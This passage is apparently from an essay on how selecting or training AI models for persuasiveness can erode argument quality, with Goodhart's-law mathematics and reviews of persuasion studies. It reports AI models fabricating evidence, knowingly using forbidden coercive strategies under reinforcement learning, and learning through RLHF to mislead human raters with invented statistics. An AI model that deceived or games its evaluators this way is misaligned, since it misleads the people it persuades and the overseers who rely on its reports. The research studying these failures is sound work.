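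Among the GPT-4o experiments, arguments against the theories had their clearest advantage over arguments for them when the model was told to use only accurate claims. That instruction reduced the share of plainly false claims in arguments for the theories from 22.8% to 5.9%. Those arguments lost more than half their effect, while arguments against the theories lost little. Part of the loss occurred because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. Among conversations where the model would have argued either side, the advantage was only 3.1 points, and the margin of error extended almost to zero.

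Premise 1 therefore holds in these experiments mainly when the persuader can't make up its evidence. Even then, belief in the theories rose by 4.6 points, because the model could choose suggestive facts and leave out their context. A persuader arguing about morality can do the same, and often has fewer facts that anyone could check.

Moral dilemmas can't be settled by fact-checking, so *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used a model's own consistent answer in place of the truth. The researchers asked four models 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas, several times and in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model was consistent. The models then debated each other on both sides of each question, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winners. All four debaters were more persuasive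 when they defended the answer they had given earlier.

This could mean that a model's usual answer has better reasons behind it. But when the researchers repeated a question with different debaters, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time, which suggests that its own leanings decided many debates. Models trained on similar text probably lean the same way on many dilemmas, so a debater may have won with its usual answer because the judge already leaned that way. When GPT-5-chat compared the arguments without being told their origin, it rated those against a model's usual answer as clearer and more relevant. If those ratings are accurate, the less persuasive arguments were better. But a language model's ratings are weak evidence about quality, so the result gives little support to either view.

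### What the link depends on

In most of this research, listeners heard or read arguments that had taken little searching to find. The lazy speaker Mercier describes offers the first decent reason he thinks of. In one test, Trouche and colleagues randomly drew five arguments for the right answer from those that participants had written, and between 33% and 63% of readers with the wrong answer accepted each one. People's ability to evaluate arguments developed among speakers like these, rather than in response to a process that writes a thousand drafts and discards 999.

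Public arguments also have to persuade many people at once. Newspaper readers have different blind spots, so a phrase that wins over one may annoy another, while a good reason has some force for most of them. A persuader who only has to convince one known judge can adapt to that judge. Mercier notes that political arguments work better when they appeal to their audience's core values. When Carro and colleagues described to models a judge whose outlook conflicted with the models' earlier answers, the models often chose to argue the judge's side.

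Opponents' replies can undo a great deal of persuasion. After the conversations in the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, the researchers told participants who had heard the case for a theory that the model had misled them, and a second model rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. These participants were corrected immediately, by a system that had information about which claims to rebut. The donor with the charity's letter has nobody to do this for her, though some researchers hope that debates between AI systems could.

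People are less likely to pass on claims they can't defend because they care about their reputation. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Arguing against the theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguing for it raised that share by at most 8.8 points, and the rise was not statistically significant for any model, even though private belief had moved about equally in both directions. The researchers suggest that people were more careful about false content when others would see it. If so, a persuader who talks to each person alone avoids this check.

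Feedback from the world helps more simply, by showing people their mistakes. Someone who believes that the ball costs ten cents can add up the prices and find that they come to $1.20 instead of $1.10. But a person can't check in this way whether she owes strangers a tenth of her income.

Governments and sects removed these safeguards long before AI. In 1933 the Nazi government set up a propaganda ministry that controlled the German press and radio, and in 1939 it made listening to foreign broadcasts a crime. Germans could still find reasons to doubt what they heard, but they had far fewer chances to hear an opponent reply, and those who doubted in public risked prison or worse. In 1977 the preacher Jim Jones moved most of his followers from California to a remote settlement in Guyana, where he controlled the news that reached them. In November 1978 more than 900 people died there, most from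 poison he had told them to drink.

In both cases, people acted partly because of fear and force, so we can't tell how much they were persuaded. But Mercier's account explains why bad arguments can succeed in such places. When people who already agree exchange arguments, they pile up reasons for their shared view without examining them closely, and their views sometimes become more extreme. Jones didn't need to be an exceptional reasoner, because nobody around him could safely point out the flaws in his arguments.

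The correlations and experiments that support premise 1 also concern arguments that people or models made in the ordinary way, such as a student's explanation or a message written for one experiment. None of these researchers generated thousands of arguments for one reader and kept the most persuasive. A relationship that holds across a whole range can be weak at the top. How much people train predicts how fast they run, for example, but it is much less useful for predicting who will win an Olympic final, because every finalist trains hard. The charity's best fifty drafts may likewise all contain decent reasons for the duty to give. The top draft could then win mostly because of the hospital ward and the donor's own turns of phrase, even if good reasons beat bad ones among the other drafts.

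## A mathematical model of how selection breaks the link

An equation can describe how the charity's best fifty drafts differ from the rest. For each draft, let S be how persuasive the donor finds it, Q the part of S that comes from the quality of its reasons, and E its excess persuasiveness, all measured relative to the average draft. Then S = Q + E. The model assumes that the simulated donor is accurate, so the score the charity sees is S.

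In this model, premise 2 is the claim that E varies from draft to draft. If every letter gained the same 20 points from the charity's good name, the charity would rank the drafts as it would by their reasons alone. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about proxies in general, and adds that whether further optimizing an imperfect proxy helps or hurts depends on how E is distributed and how it relates to Q.

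### When both parts follow bell curves

Suppose first that Q and E follow bell curves and are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. Write mean(Q | S = s) for the average quality of drafts that score s. To find it, split Q into a part proportional to the score and a remainder, Q = bS + R, and choose b so that R has no correlation with S. This requires b = cov(Q, S)/var(S), where the variance, var, measures how widely a quantity spreads and the covariance, cov, measures how far two quantities vary together. Because Q and E are independent, cov(Q, S) = var(Q) and var(S) = var(Q) + var(E). With bell curves, R is then independent of S, so its average is zero at every score, and

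mean(Q | S = s) = s · var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E)).

For example, suppose the average draft scores 50 and Q and E each have a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 10 points. The fraction is then one half. A letter that scores 80 is 30 points above average, and on average 15 of those points come from better reasons.

The highest of ten draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 is on average 1.54 above the mean, and the highest of a thousand is 3.24 above it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard result that this average for n draws never exceeds √(2 log n) and approaches that value as n grows. The charity's scores have a standard deviation of about 14, so the best of ten drafts should score about 72 and the best of a thousand about 96. Half of each gain comes from better reasons, which are about 11 points better than average in the best of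 ten and about 23 points better in the best of a thousand. If the charity could select on quality directly, the reasons in the best of a thousand would be 32 points better than average.

The overstatement grows from 11 points with ten drafts to 23 with a thousand. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) states the general rule that if the proxy and the goal have correlation ρ, a fraction ρ² of the expected gain is real and the rest is noise.

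The scores also become less useful for comparing the best drafts with one another. The correlation between score and quality is 0.71 across all the charity's drafts, but only 0.35 among the top fifty of a thousand.

### When excess persuasiveness has a heavy tail

Under a bell curve, extreme values are so rare that a very high score almost always requires both parts to be high. A *heavy-tailed* quantity has extreme values much more often. Personal wealth is an example, since some people are thousands of times richer than average, while nobody is twice as tall as the average adult.

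Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what happens if excess persuasiveness behaves like wealth. In the terms of the charity's problem, their theorem has these conditions:

- Q and E are independent, and Q has a finite average.
- E is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. If E₁ and E₂ are two independent draws of E, then P(E₁ + E₂ > x) / P(E > x) approaches 2 as x grows. In words, when the sum of two draws is huge, a single huge draw almost always accounts for it, and it could have been either one.
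- The tail of Q is much lighter than the tail of E. For some p > 1, the ratio tᵖ · P(Q > t) / P(E > t) approaches 0 as t grows.

The conclusion is that as the threshold t rises,

mean(Q | Q + E ≥ t) → mean(Q).

If the charity keeps raising the score a letter needs to be accepted, the expected quality of an accepted letter falls back toward that of an average draft. Picking the highest-scoring letter from more and more drafts has much the same effect. The donor would receive letters that move her enormously but whose reasons are, on average, no better than those in a randomly chosen draft.

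The proof depends on how little a good argument helps a draft reach an extreme score. Suppose a draft needs 10 points and good reasons supply 2 of them, so a draft with good reasons needs 8 from E. If E follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a value above 8 is about 80 million times more likely than a value above 10, so most drafts that reach the threshold will have good reasons. If instead the chance that E exceeds x falls only as 1/x³, a value above 8 is about twice as likely as a value above 10. At a threshold of 1,000, the same 2 points make success only 0.6% more likely, so drafts with good and poor reasons get through at almost the same rate.

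Kwa and colleagues proved a result in the other direction. If Q has no upper limit and is independent of E, and the tail of E falls off faster than any exponential curve, as a bell curve does, then the expected quality of the selected argument grows without limit as selection gets stronger. So whether strong selection finds excellent arguments or average ones can depend entirely on how common extreme values of E are.

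### One trick in a thousand drafts

Limits describe what happens as selection becomes infinitely strong, but the charity writes only a thousand drafts. Suppose that quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, that ordinary noise in E has a standard deviation of 0.5, and that one draft in every 1,000 contains a trick that adds 6 points to E. The trick might be a closing line that echoes something the donor's late mother used to say. It is equally likely to appear whether the draft's reasons are good or bad.

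| Drafts written | Expected quality of the winner without tricks | Expected quality with tricks | Expected score with tricks | Chance that the winner contains the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.8 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.24 | 2.03 | 3.1 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 1.27 | 5.3 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 3.44 | 1.35 | 7.7 | almost 100% |

With ten drafts, the trick hardly ever turns up, and selection works almost as well as it would without the trick. With a thousand, the trick usually turns up in at least one draft, which then nearly always wins. Quality is lowest at about 3,000 drafts, where the winner's reasons are only 0.84 better than average. With more drafts, quality rises again, because several drafts contain the trick and the charity in effect chooses the best of those. The charity would need more than 50,000 drafts to match the quality it got with a hundred.

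The charity cannot see the fall in its own figures, because the winner's score keeps rising. Knowing the bell-curve formula would not protect the donor either. A donor who allowed for the ordinary noise but didn't know about the trick would discount the score by a fifth and expect the highest-scoring of a thousand drafts to have a quality of about 4.3, when it is really 1.27.

The harm depends heavily on how many points the trick adds. If it added 1 point instead of 6, only about 2% of the winners among 10,000 drafts would contain it, and quality would hardly suffer. A rare trick does harm if it adds more than good reasons and ordinary noise can add together.

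E is not strictly heavy-tailed in this example, because no trick is worth more than 6 points. The reassuring theorem therefore applies, and quality eventually grows without limit as the number of drafts increases. But quality falls by more than a third between a hundred drafts and a thousand, so the theorem is of little use to someone who stops at a thousand.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n selection to an auction, where the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value. They describe four paths that true quality can take as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The example fits none of these, because quality rises, falls and rises again. Their theorem allows at most one turning point, but it seems to need the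 extra condition that average quality changes direction at most once as the score goes up.

### Benign, weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) asked whether score and quality are still positively correlated among the highest-scoring candidates in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They called Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimization becomes useless and *strong* when it becomes harmful. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If E follows an exponential curve, which lies on the border between light and heavy tails, average quality rises and then levels off as the score keeps climbing. If E follows a power law, such as the 1/x³ curve, average quality rises at first and then falls back to the overall average. During that fall, score and quality are negatively correlated, so among the highest-scoring arguments, those with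 higher scores are worse on average.

If quality also has a heavy tail, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. An audience would be fairly safe if it found a few exceptionally good arguments overwhelmingly persuasive, because selection would then mostly pick those arguments.

From the power-law case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule that keeping a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can backfire, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the goal. With a correlation of 0.99, the rule allows keeping only the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The debate-site experts' scores for cogency and effectiveness had a correlation of 0.81, so someone selecting for effectiveness could discard only about the least effective quarter of the arguments before risking harm. The rule assumes heavy-tailed excess, so this figure only illustrates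 how demanding the rule is.

These results assume that Q and E are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and define the outcomes by what happens to the goal itself:

| Outcome | Expected quality as selection grows stronger | Correlation of score and quality among the best |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Rises to its maximum | Stays positive |
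| Benign | Rises to its maximum | Shrinks to zero |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of the maximum | Not part of the definition |
| Strong | Sinks to its minimum | Not part of the definition |

"Strong" in their sense is therefore a worse outcome than "strong" in the 2024 sense. By their definitions, a return to average quality is "weak", and the charity example with its bell curves is "benign".

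For bell curves that are not independent, the average quality of drafts that score above a high threshold m is approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of Q, b the variance of E, and c their covariance. With c = 0 this is the earlier fraction. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that quality varies more than excess, and then the fraction is always positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. Suppose that Q has a standard deviation of 1, that E has one of 3, and that the two have a correlation of −0.5, so drafts with better reasons tend to have less of everything else. Then a = 1, b = 9 and c = −1.5, and the fraction is about −0.07. The best of a thousand such drafts would on average have reasons about 0.6 standard deviations worse than those in a random draft.

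The numerator a + c is the covariance of quality and score. It is negative only if better arguments persuade less than worse ones across the whole range of drafts, which contradicts premise 1. So under bell curves, premise 1 guarantees that selection raises average quality. Selection can lower quality while better arguments ordinarily persuade more only if something behaves differently at the top of the range, as the trick does.

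In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, E is heavy-tailed, and its extreme values occur mainly when the goal is close to its minimum of zero. Selection then drives the expected goal down to zero. An audience would be in this position if only arguments with almost no reasons had room for the most powerful appeals.

A similar failure can occur without heavy tails if right and wrong answers differ in how widely their scores spread. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With few candidates, the side with the higher average usually wins. With many, the side with the wider spread does. If both follow bell curves, the balance tips at roughly

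n* = exp( (μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²) ),

where μ is a side's average score and σ its standard deviation.

In the charity example, suppose the duty to give is real and a model writes arguments both for and against it. Let the arguments for it average 1 point with a standard deviation of 1, and the arguments against it average 0. If the arguments against it have a standard deviation of 1.25, the most persuasive of them overtakes the most persuasive argument for the duty after about 3,000 drafts. If the standard deviation is 1.5, this happens after about 7. A small difference in how much the arguments against the duty vary can therefore decide which side has the most persuasive argument when a charity writes a hundred drafts.

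Yano and colleagues also propose a way to stop in time without knowing which answers are right. They fit two bell curves to the scores and assume the curve with the higher average contains the right answers. That assumption is premise 1, so the method can't help anyone who doubts it.

### Four ways that selection goes wrong

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide failures of this kind by cause into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms, which often occur together. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add that these forms tend to appear in a rough order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial.

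In the regressional case, selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Suppose a newspaper invites essays on whether eating meat is wrong, and readers vote for the most convincing. The winning essay is probably better reasoned than most entries, but it also had better prose or luckier timing, so anyone who judges its reasoning by its margin of victory will overrate it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

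*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that this hardly belongs under Goodhart's law, which suggests that something has gone unexpectedly wrong, whereas the voters have done as well as an imperfect measure allows. That is fair if the aim is to pick a good essay, but a reader who wants to know how confident to be that eating meat is wrong still has to correct for the overestimate. Demski and Garrabrant consider this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because someone who knows how noisy the proxy is can discount it by the right amount, as the bell-curve formula does.

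*Causal.* A feature may be correlated with good arguments without making them good. People who write well about assisted dying often mention that they have changed their minds about it, because people who think hard about a difficult question sometimes do. A campaigner who notices this can add "I used to believe the opposite" to every leaflet, and readers will trust the leaflets more, but the arguments in them will be no stronger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a model trained to predict answer quality may learn to reward length itself, and selecting answers by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

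In the *extremal* case, a relationship that holds among ordinary arguments fails among extreme ones. In everyday debate over whether a country should admit more refugees, people who describe refugees' lives in detail usually know more about the subject, so their arguments tend to be better as well as more moving. A search for the most moving argument may end with a minute-by-minute account of one child's drowning, which contains no information about how many people the country could house or what would happen to those it turned away. The trick in the worked example is also extremal. Up to a score of about 4, a higher score means better reasons, but somewhat above that, it means the draft contains the trick.

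Demski and Garrabrant find this form especially worrying because it may not appear under weak optimization. A discount would still work in principle if it were based on a reliable estimate of how often such extremes occur. But they doubt that anyone's prior expectations can reliably expose proposals that have been optimized to look good by those same expectations. The donor is in this position because the charity chose her letter for its fit with what she already finds plausible.

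*Adversarial.* Other people may exploit the proxy for their own goals. Suppose a hospital decides who should get donor kidneys first by asking a panel of citizens which moral arguments they find most convincing. The panel's reactions may be a reasonable guide as long as nobody tries to influence them. But a private clinic whose patients are mostly young could use an AI system to find the most convincing argument for giving priority to the young, whether or not the argument is good, and submit it to the panel. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the clinic selects first, knowing that the hospital will select on the same measure afterwards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warned that its results might not hold in such cases, because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

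### What the mathematics leaves open

No theorem can determine how heavy the tail of human susceptibility is. There is some evidence about *reward models*, which developers train to predict how highly people will rate a reply. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 chatbot replies with one such model, and the scores formed roughly a bell curve. Scores for random text mostly had a similar distribution, though one test was ambiguous. An automated search for text with extremely high scores found only modest gains. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and they scored general replies instead of moral arguments. A light tail in the scores also suggests but doesn't prove that the errors have a light tail.

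People may differ from reward models in this respect. Some people join cults after a few conversations, which suggests that a few messages have enormous effects on particular listeners. But in the first conspiracy-theory experiment, very large changes of mind came more often from arguments against a theory than from arguments for one. If true conclusions have the heavier tail, selection may favour them. However, that experiment measured how different people responded to unselected conversations, and the charity needs to know how one person would respond to thousands of drafts.

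A scale from 0 to 100 also limits how far stated belief can move, so E cannot be strictly heavy-tailed on it. Kwa and colleagues say of reward models that the practical question is whether a heavy-tailed curve fits the values that can occur. For the charity, the question is how often a search of realistic size will find something that moves the donor far more than any reasons could.

It is also unclear whether E and Q trade off. Both could come from the same skill, and then the most moving writers would also tend to reason well. Or they could trade off because space is limited, since a one-page letter that devotes three paragraphs to the hospital ward has less room to answer objections. Because E is defined as whatever quality doesn't explain, we can make it average zero at every level of quality, but that doesn't make it independent of quality.

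Kwa and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example where E varies widely for arguments of middling quality and is exactly zero for very good and very bad ones. The average of E is zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores come almost entirely from middling arguments. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the winner's expected quality approaches the average, but the tail probabilities suggest that it approaches the top of the middling range, one standard deviation above average. Either way, strong selection doesn't pick the excellent arguments, even though E has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence also explains why earlier experiments found that quality fell under strong optimization, even though the reward models Kwa and colleagues tested had light tails.

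The model also assumes that the donor stays the same. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system recommending content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The designers' measure underestimated this drift, but its correlation with the user's real satisfaction was 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the system. The version that scored highest on the measure produced a real satisfaction of 986, while the best version produced 56,539. They offer this as an illustration, not as evidence about real users. A donor who received a selected letter every month might change what she counts as a good reason, and a score based on her old letters would not reflect that change.

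Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that strong failure is plausibly the default under heavy optimization, and that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand. The theorems don't establish that failure is the default, because they show that it follows from some combinations of E and Q and not from others, but not which combination is typical. The claim about the breaking point is more persuasive, because the formula for it requires the averages and spreads of right and wrong answers, which someone who can't yet tell right answers from wrong ones doesn't have.

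*Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes looking for the point where the link breaks afterwards, by ranking a fixed pool of candidates by score and measuring the true quality of a sample at each rank. This shows whether quality keeps rising towards the top. For mathematics or code, a program can check each answer. For letters about the duty to give, the charity would need raters whose judgment of the reasons did not depend on how moving they found the letter.

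## What training for persuasion does where facts can be checked

A fact-checker can test the claims in a political argument, and an auditor can compare a prosecutor's speech with the evidence in the case, but a fact-checker can't settle whether the donor owes a tenth of her income to strangers. Researchers have used such checkable material to see what happens to accuracy when they select or train language models for persuasiveness, as premise 3 describes. Accuracy is only part of an argument's quality, but researchers can measure it without asking anyone how convincing the argument feels.

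### Choosing the most persuasive reply

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest test, three experiments on British politics with 76,977 adults in the UK. A preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, gives the method and results in more detail. In each conversation, one of 19 language models tried to persuade a participant of an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

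GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, then picked out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A version with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. Professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.84.

In some conversations, the researchers selected replies much as the charity selects letters. They trained a copy of GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations, to predict from everything said so far how much the person would change their mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This best-of-n selection avoids one weakness in the charity's plan, because the reward model was trained on real people's reactions.

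The researchers tried this on two open versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Selection raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, at least matching that of a much larger GPT-4o from August 2024. Premise 3 predicts both changes, although accuracy fell only slightly.

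Selection helped less with models that their developers had already trained heavily, adding 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models' replies vary less, so the reward model has less to choose from. This fits the mathematical model of selection, in which picking the best of 12 replies gains little if the replies hardly differ.

The researchers also trained the open models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations. This raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points but had no detectable effect on persuasion. Training on persuasive text therefore doesn't always make a model less accurate. In these experiments, accuracy fell under the method that made the models more persuasive.

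Accuracy fell much more between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI had changed the model's training in the meantime, but outsiders don't know how, or whether the new training rewarded anything like persuasiveness. Persuasiveness and accuracy can therefore move in opposite directions in a widely used product. This is weaker evidence for premise 3 than the experiments with the reward model, where the researchers controlled what changed.

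The instructions given to a model also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers randomly assigned one of eight strategies, and the most persuasive, which told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence, had an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than that simple instruction. Giving the model information about the participant, such as their starting opinion and their reasons for it, added only 0.43 points on average. This suggests the charity may gain less than it expects from the donor's old letters, at least if people respond to a moral appeal as they do to a political one.

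The instruction to use facts also made some models less accurate. With it, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the share of accurate claims fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment.

The researchers used a statistical model to predict which combinations of model, instruction and training would persuade people most, and examined the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These conversations had a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They averaged 22.1 checkable claims each, compared with 5.6, and 29.7% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. Multiplying these figures gives about 6.6 inaccurate and 15.5 accurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9 and 4.7 in the average conversation.

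### Whether the false claims do the persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues checked in two ways whether these figures meant that the models persuaded people by telling them falsehoods, and found no evidence that they did. First, they told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points. The persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference that chance could easily have produced. Second, they compared all the conditions in their experiments and found that, after controlling for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive.

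In the first test, inaccurate claims rose by only 2.51 points, so the model barely followed the instruction and the test can't show what thorough fabrication would do. The second test covers a much wider range of accuracy, but it compares the averages of whole conditions, so it could miss a false claim that worked unusually well in a few conversations.

Together, the two results suggest that participants responded to the amount of apparent evidence. Someone in a nine-minute conversation can't look up twenty claims, so a false statistic probably persuades about as well as a true one. If so, selecting for persuasiveness favours replies with more claims, and accuracy falls as a side effect, possibly because a model uses the facts it knows well first and then adds others it knows less well.

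This differs from the trick in the mathematical example, which had nothing to do with the reasons in the letter. More relevant evidence normally makes an argument better, because a cogent argument needs sufficient evidence. Some of the extra persuasion in the 500 conversations may therefore have been deserved, since participants heard about three times as many accurate claims. The rest is excess persuasiveness, which includes whatever the false claims added and probably some of what the true ones added, since a model arguing for one side chooses facts that favour it. The fact-checks couldn't measure this selectiveness.

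The number of claims also can't explain the whole gain in persuasion. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim went with an increase of 0.30 points. In the open models, selection by the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The rate comes from comparing strategies and may not apply to selection by the reward model. If it does, most of the gain came from something else, such as more relevant facts or better phrasing, and nobody knows how much of that was an improvement in quality.

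False claims may matter most when a position has little true evidence behind it. That would reconcile the finding about false claims with Costello and colleagues' experiments, where arguments for conspiracy theories lost much of their force without false claims. Someone can defend either side of most disputes about taxes or housing with true statements, so adding false ones helps little.

### A prosecutor that learns from the jury

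Unlike choosing among 12 replies, reinforcement learning changes the model that writes them. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used it to train small language models as prosecutors, using 1,221 trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor addressed a juror three times and was supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence from the trial. A larger language model played the juror and gave its probability of convicting after each speech.

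The reward for a game was

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · f,

where μ₀ is the juror's initial probability of convicting, μ₃ is the probability after the third speech, and f is a score for writing in the required format. The prosecutor earned nothing for honesty and lost nothing for making things up.

The researchers trained on 1,121 trials and tested on the other 100. A neutral juror started with a belief in guilt of 0.5, and a stubborn one started at 0.1. Training increased the average rise in the stubborn juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for a prosecutor with 4 billion parameters, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. The largest possible rise was 0.9, and the trained prosecutors brought this juror's belief to about 0.96 on average.

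Fabrications, meaning evidence that wasn't on the list, rose from about one per game to more than six. The prosecutors also distorted real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror, for example by urging it to update its belief. The models also fabricated more in test conversations about selling houses and giving nutritional advice, although they had trained only on trials.

After training, 73% of games with the neutral juror contained false information, compared with nearly all games with the stubborn one. This may be because the prosecutor has the same list of evidence in both cases but needs a stronger case to convince the stubborn juror. Moving a juror from 50% to 96% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 24, while moving one from 10% to 96% takes a ratio of 216, nine times as large. A judge who starts out sceptical but can't check claims may therefore give a persuader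 more reason to invent them.

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games for 42 strategies, 31 of which they classed as acceptable and 11 as misaligned, meaning deceptive or coercive. They measured how strongly each strategy's use correlated with the juror's final belief, after removing differences between trials, models and instructions. False information, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror's beliefs were among the strategies with the strongest positive correlations, but appeals to logic, an acceptable strategy, also had a positive correlation. Since the reward didn't distinguish between acceptable and misaligned strategies, training could reinforce whichever successful ones were easiest to find.

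A strategy classified as acceptable here is also not necessarily a good reason. Anchoring, another acceptable strategy associated with greater belief, works by making an early figure or idea the reference point for later judgments. A prosecutor could persuade by anchoring without making any false claim, and the excess persuasiveness would not show up in the count of fabrications.

The models didn't always recognise their own inventions. When the researchers asked prosecutor models whether fabricated claims were true, versions from later in training accepted more of them than earlier versions did. The models also made more errors when asked mid-trial, while still playing the prosecutor. Some of the fabrication was therefore a mistake rather than an attempt to deceive.

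Wei and colleagues tried several remedies:

- *Instructions.* A prompt that defined the acceptable and unacceptable strategies cut misaligned strategies by 6.2% in the smaller model and 13.8% in the larger one before reinforcement learning began. The benefit faded during training. The models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they knew a strategy was forbidden, and they used it anyway.
- *Good examples.* Imitating honest speeches by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, reduced misaligned strategies in the smaller prosecutor by 45.1%. Reinforcement learning wore away much of this gain too.
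- *A penalty.* Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy cut them by more than half in both models. The rise in the juror's belief improved by only about a quarter, far less than without the penalty. Adding the honest examples gave the best balance, with 72.1% fewer misaligned strategies in the smaller model and 60.5% fewer in the larger.
- *Training to spot fabrications.* The models became almost perfect at this, but used misaligned strategies about as often as before.

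The penalty worked better against coercion than against distortion of the facts. It depended on another model detecting the misconduct, which that model could do because each trial came with a list of what counted as evidence.

The study's main weakness is that the same language model played the juror and audited the prosecutor's speeches, and no human served as a juror. A language model may be easier to sway than people, or be swayed by different things. The prosecutors were also tiny compared with the strongest systems of 2026, and no defence lawyer answered them. The sixfold rise in fabrication is good evidence that this kind of reward can teach a model to fabricate, but it doesn't show how often a jury would believe the fabrications.

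### Human approval and simulated audiences

An earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), did use human judges. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model to give replies that people rate highly. The two tasks were answering questions about passages several thousand words long and writing computer programs. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone, but a rater who approves an answer has in effect accepted the case for it.

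For the questions, the researchers trained the models on reward models that imitated human ratings. For the programs, they first watched people check code and found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded a model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests. Then 35 experienced readers judged answers from before and after training, and 10 computing students did the same for programs. The readers had the passage in front of them and three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program.

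Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6.0 to 9.4 points on the questions and by 14.3 points on the programs, while the share of correct answers barely changed. People also became worse at catching mistakes. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training with one of the two reward models, readers approved 41.0% of the answers from before training and 65.1% of those from after. For programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. With the first reward model, readers' overall error rate reached 58.5%, worse than guessing between the two available answers.

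The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and consistent arguments. Their programs were harder to read and passed the few tests people thought to write. Judges spent slightly more time checking the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being lazy.

The proxy probably caused the problem. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for being correct, and correctness improved while the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. No such reward exists for moral arguments. The models were small and dated from 2023. The time limits were also tight, so a patient expert might have caught more errors. A method that had almost perfectly detected deliberate sabotage in another model did no better than chance on these models.

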